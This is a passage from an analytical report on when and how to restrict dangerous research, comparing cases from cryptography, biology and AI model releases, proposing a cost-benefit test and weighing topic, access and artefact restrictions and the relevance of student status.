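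| Reported pause in code-breaking research, 2026 | Very high | Unknown: the methods are secret | High if rivals lack the method | Possible, but it takes years |
| Proposed ban on research towards superintelligence | Extinction, according to its supporters | Low for any one paper | Tiny for one paper, possibly large for all of them | Disputed |

The others concern the restriction:

| Case | Step nobody can take back | Time until others catch up | Cost to research and newcomers | Fairness |
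|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic cryptography | Publishing the paper | None for the main results, which were already public | Two students did not present their own work | Secrecy orders came without reasons, an end date or an appeal |
| GPT-2 | Releasing the weights | About six months | Most outsiders could not study the full model | Public reasons and a planned review, but no appeal |
| Conference review | Posting a preprint | None if a preprint is online | Small | Authors can reply, and the chairs decide |
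| Toxic-molecule experiment | Publicising the idea | Probably short: the data were open | Small | Voluntary, with outside reviewers |
| Evo 2 | Releasing the weights | Short for users who can retrain the model | Vaccine researchers got a weaker tool | Public reasons, but the developers decided alone |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Releasing the weights, which has not happened | A few months to nearly two years | Learners lack the record that would help them qualify | Published conditions, but no independent appeal |
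| Reported code-breaking pause | Disclosing the method | Unknown | It may stop tests of new encryption | No published end date or appeal |
| Proposed research ban | Publishing a cheaper training method | About six months if only the US stopped | Whole lines of research would end | Members could change the definitions, but there is no independent appeal |

### Where the cases agree and where they split

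The cases are most alike on fairness, and nearly all of them do badly on it. None let people appeal a binding decision to an independent body. The voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s came closest, because authors could ask a committee for a second opinion and were free to ignore it. VandeHei compares the NSA's examination of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", although he also thinks it is smart and proactive. He may be right about both, but outsiders can't check whether a secret decision was a good one.

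Reviewers also rarely stopped a publication. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none of which reported ever having refused a paper on biosecurity grounds. AI conferences have rejected only a handful of papers. The NSA found problems in two of the first 46 papers it reviewed. Dangerous papers may be rare, or reviewers may be bad at recognising them. The low agreement between conference committees suggests that poor recognition is at least part of the reason.

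Cases that rank high on severity often rank low on directness, and vice versa. The toxic-molecule experiment concerned weapons that kill people, but turning a list of designs into a weapon takes much more work. GPT-2 was usable as soon as someone downloaded it, but it mostly produced poorly written text. Someone who considered only severity would have put tighter restrictions on the list of molecules than on a model that can break into computers.

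How long a restriction should last depends on how much time defenders need to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. If defenders have so little time, even a delay of a few months is valuable.

Rivals can also use the delay to catch up. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, one source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures were right and the Chinese companies kept working, the pause would already have used up almost two thirds of the lead. But the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, and the gap in code-breaking could be quite different.

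In 2026, Anthropic published one set of cryptography results but withheld the methods behind another. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so engineers could learn from them before anyone was harmed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this, because the world was still choosing its new encryption. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would break every method. In December, Anthropic kept its methods secret because the weaknesses were in encryption that people already rely on.

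The topic was the same, but the severity and the time defenders needed had changed. Yet the limits Anthropic set for its customers in December are based on topic, and they would probably block much of the work the company had published in July.

### A simple cost-benefit test

A restriction pays for itself if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the benefit it destroys:

(p_open − p_restricted) × H > C

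p_open is the chance of serious misuse if the result is freely available, and p_restricted is the chance if it is not. H is the harm from such misuse. C is the benefit lost through restriction, including the defensive work that people can no longer do. If the estimate of p_restricted already includes the added risk from losing that defensive work, that risk should not be counted again in C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would be $100 billion, the lost benefit is $80 million and the chance of misuse without a restriction is 0.20%. A restriction that cuts the chance to 0.15% reduces the expected harm by $50 million, less than the lost benefit, so it fails the test. A restriction that cuts it to 0.05% reduces the expected harm by $150 million and passes, although the research is equally dangerous in both cases. To break even, the restriction has to cut the chance by the lost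 benefit divided by the harm (C/H), which is 0.08 percentage points.

The benefit of a restriction depends on how soon others catch up. If the 0.20% risk is spread evenly over five years and a copy appears after six months, even a perfect restriction removes only a tenth of the risk, a reduction worth $20 million. A short restriction also costs less, so it may still pass.

For exploratory research, C is often the hardest number to estimate. A US government-commissioned study of the bird flu experiments quantified the risk of an accident but described the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues explain that analysts can list the steps leading to a laboratory accident and estimate the probability of each, but they can't list what research will discover. Critics of the 1918 flu reconstruction called its promised benefits vague. The researchers who carried it out later argued that it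 had perhaps helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic.

Experts also disagree about the benefits. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* describes how European virologists wrote to the European Commission's president in 2013 to warn against prohibiting dual-use research. Two months later, the Foundation for Vaccine Research wrote to him disputing many of the benefits.

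To get around this problem, Farquhar and colleagues propose adding the expected harm to the price of the grant and letting scientists decide whether the project is still worth funding. With the numbers above, the open project would cost an extra $200 million and a version with a 0.05% risk would cost an extra $50 million, which would give the researchers a strong reason to find a safer design. Either insurers or public risk assessors could set the price. But the scheme only covers people who apply for grants, and no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the worst risks would still need a regulator.

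### Uncertain probabilities and catastrophic harms

The test is only as reliable as the estimates of p, and experts' estimates differ widely. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) uses forecasts from a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with good track records debated each other for dozens of hours. The specialists' median estimate was an 8% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2050. The forecasters' median was 1.5%. Clancy calculates that the specialists' figures imply about 20 times the annual mortality risk and 140 times the annual extinction risk implied by the forecasters' figures.

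A gap of that size can easily reverse the result. If the specialists' figures imply that an $80 million restriction prevents $150 million of harm, figures 20 times lower imply that it prevents $7.5 million, which is less than it costs. These forecasts also concern biology as a whole, and nobody has a comparable forecast for a single paper or model.

Very large values of H cause a different problem. If the possible harm is $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, a restriction that costs $80 million passes even if it cuts the chance of misuse by only one in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so almost any restriction would seem to pass. But the research it stops might also have had a tiny chance of preventing some other catastrophe, which would make C enormous too. The result then depends on which of these tiny probabilities the analyst chooses to include.

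Clancy ran into this difficulty when he asked a much broader question, whether speeding up science does more good than harm. In his model, if extinction is impossible, faster science does more good than harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people a year on average. That would be about 12 million deaths a year at today's population, far more than either group forecast. Once he includes extinction, the answer depends on how much the distant future is worth and on which group's forecasts he uses, though he leans towards those of the skilled forecasters.

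The test works reasonably well for harms with a limit, such as fake reviews or attacks on ordinary software. For a possible pandemic or the loss of human control over AI, it can show which number people disagree about but cannot settle the disagreement.

### Restricting a topic, a person or an artefact

A ban on a topic treats everyone alike, and nobody has to judge whether a particular researcher is trustworthy. It works best when the topic is narrow and easy to recognise, as with a rule against designing the genomes of viruses that infect people. Most methods in machine learning have far too many uses for such a ban, so Hagendorff would restrict only very specific strands of applied research.

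In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann was even more doubtful. In a passage Clancy quotes, he wrote of useful and harmful techniques that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He expected secrecy to last perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if better defences are on the way.

Topic bans are also hard to enforce in AI. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty on superintelligence would let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring. Researchers would be easier to detect when they tried to show that an idea works at a large scale, because that usually takes more chips.

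Restricting who has access lets the research continue. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests opening sensitive AI research systems only to trusted academic or government institutions, with identity checks, detailed logs and instant removal for dangerous behaviour. The logs are a good idea because they make it possible to hold a particular person responsible, but limiting access to institutions would exclude independent researchers.

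One of Reuters' sources said that if security clearances were required, some cryptographers from other countries could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

Restrictions on artefacts, such as code, data or weights, leave people free to study the subject and discuss what they find. For example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, reports its measurements but withholds the templates for generating the content. The researchers published the measurements because companies already sell such manipulation and defenders need to know how well it works. Their reasons are sensible, though they were judging their own paper. Conference checklists also rely on self-assessment. *ARA* (2026), a paper on checking whether research can be reproduced, answers the question about safeguards with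 one sentence saying that there is no risk of misuse. That is probably true, but an author who had overlooked a serious risk would write the same sentence.

Whether withholding an artefact helps depends on the attacker. Withholding code or weights can stop attackers with little skill or money, but it won't stop a well-funded intelligence service. It also does little about idea hazards, such as the news that a particular kind of encryption is weak.

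### Whether student status should matter

Whether someone is a student is a poor guide to their judgement. Among the students in these cases, Leahy withheld his model, while Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs. Sean Ekins and his colleagues, experienced professionals, had overlooked misuse for years. Students also range from first-year undergraduates to people about to finish a doctorate.

It is also a poor guide to danger. A complete beginner may be unable to use a technical result, while a trained professional is more likely to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* defines a high-risk researcher as someone who has the relevant expertise and resources, or whose permitted work is close to the forbidden kind. A famous professor could easily meet that definition, while most students would not.

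Supervision, skill and facilities are better criteria, though each has limits:

- A supervisor can notice a danger and stop the work, but only if the supervisor recognises it. Two faculty members at Brown were co-authors of the GPT-2 copy and supported its release.
- Skill makes accidents less likely but makes deliberate misuse easier. It is a good reason to trust someone with a fragile experiment, and no evidence of good intentions.
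- Facilities are the easiest of the three to check. An inspector can see whether a network is cut off from the internet or a laboratory is secure.

The Morris worm, which Shevlane and Dafoe mention, shows why facilities matter. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that he meant to be harmless, and it spread far more aggressively than he expected. Barring students from such research would have prevented this, but running the program on an isolated network would have prevented it too and let him finish the experiment. The researchers who studied AI-driven worms in 2026 kept theirs contained.

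Suppose a doctoral student wants to test such a worm on an isolated network with an experienced supervisor, and a senior engineer wants to test it alone at home on an ordinary internet connection. A rule against students would admit only the engineer, who is the riskier applicant.

Student status can still be useful as evidence of identity and accountability. A university email address helps confirm who someone is, and it usually means that somebody at the university can answer for the work. Being a student can also be a reason to offer someone help, such as free access to a secure server or a lawyer. In 1977, the students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig needed legal protection more than Hellman did, although their papers were no more dangerous than his.
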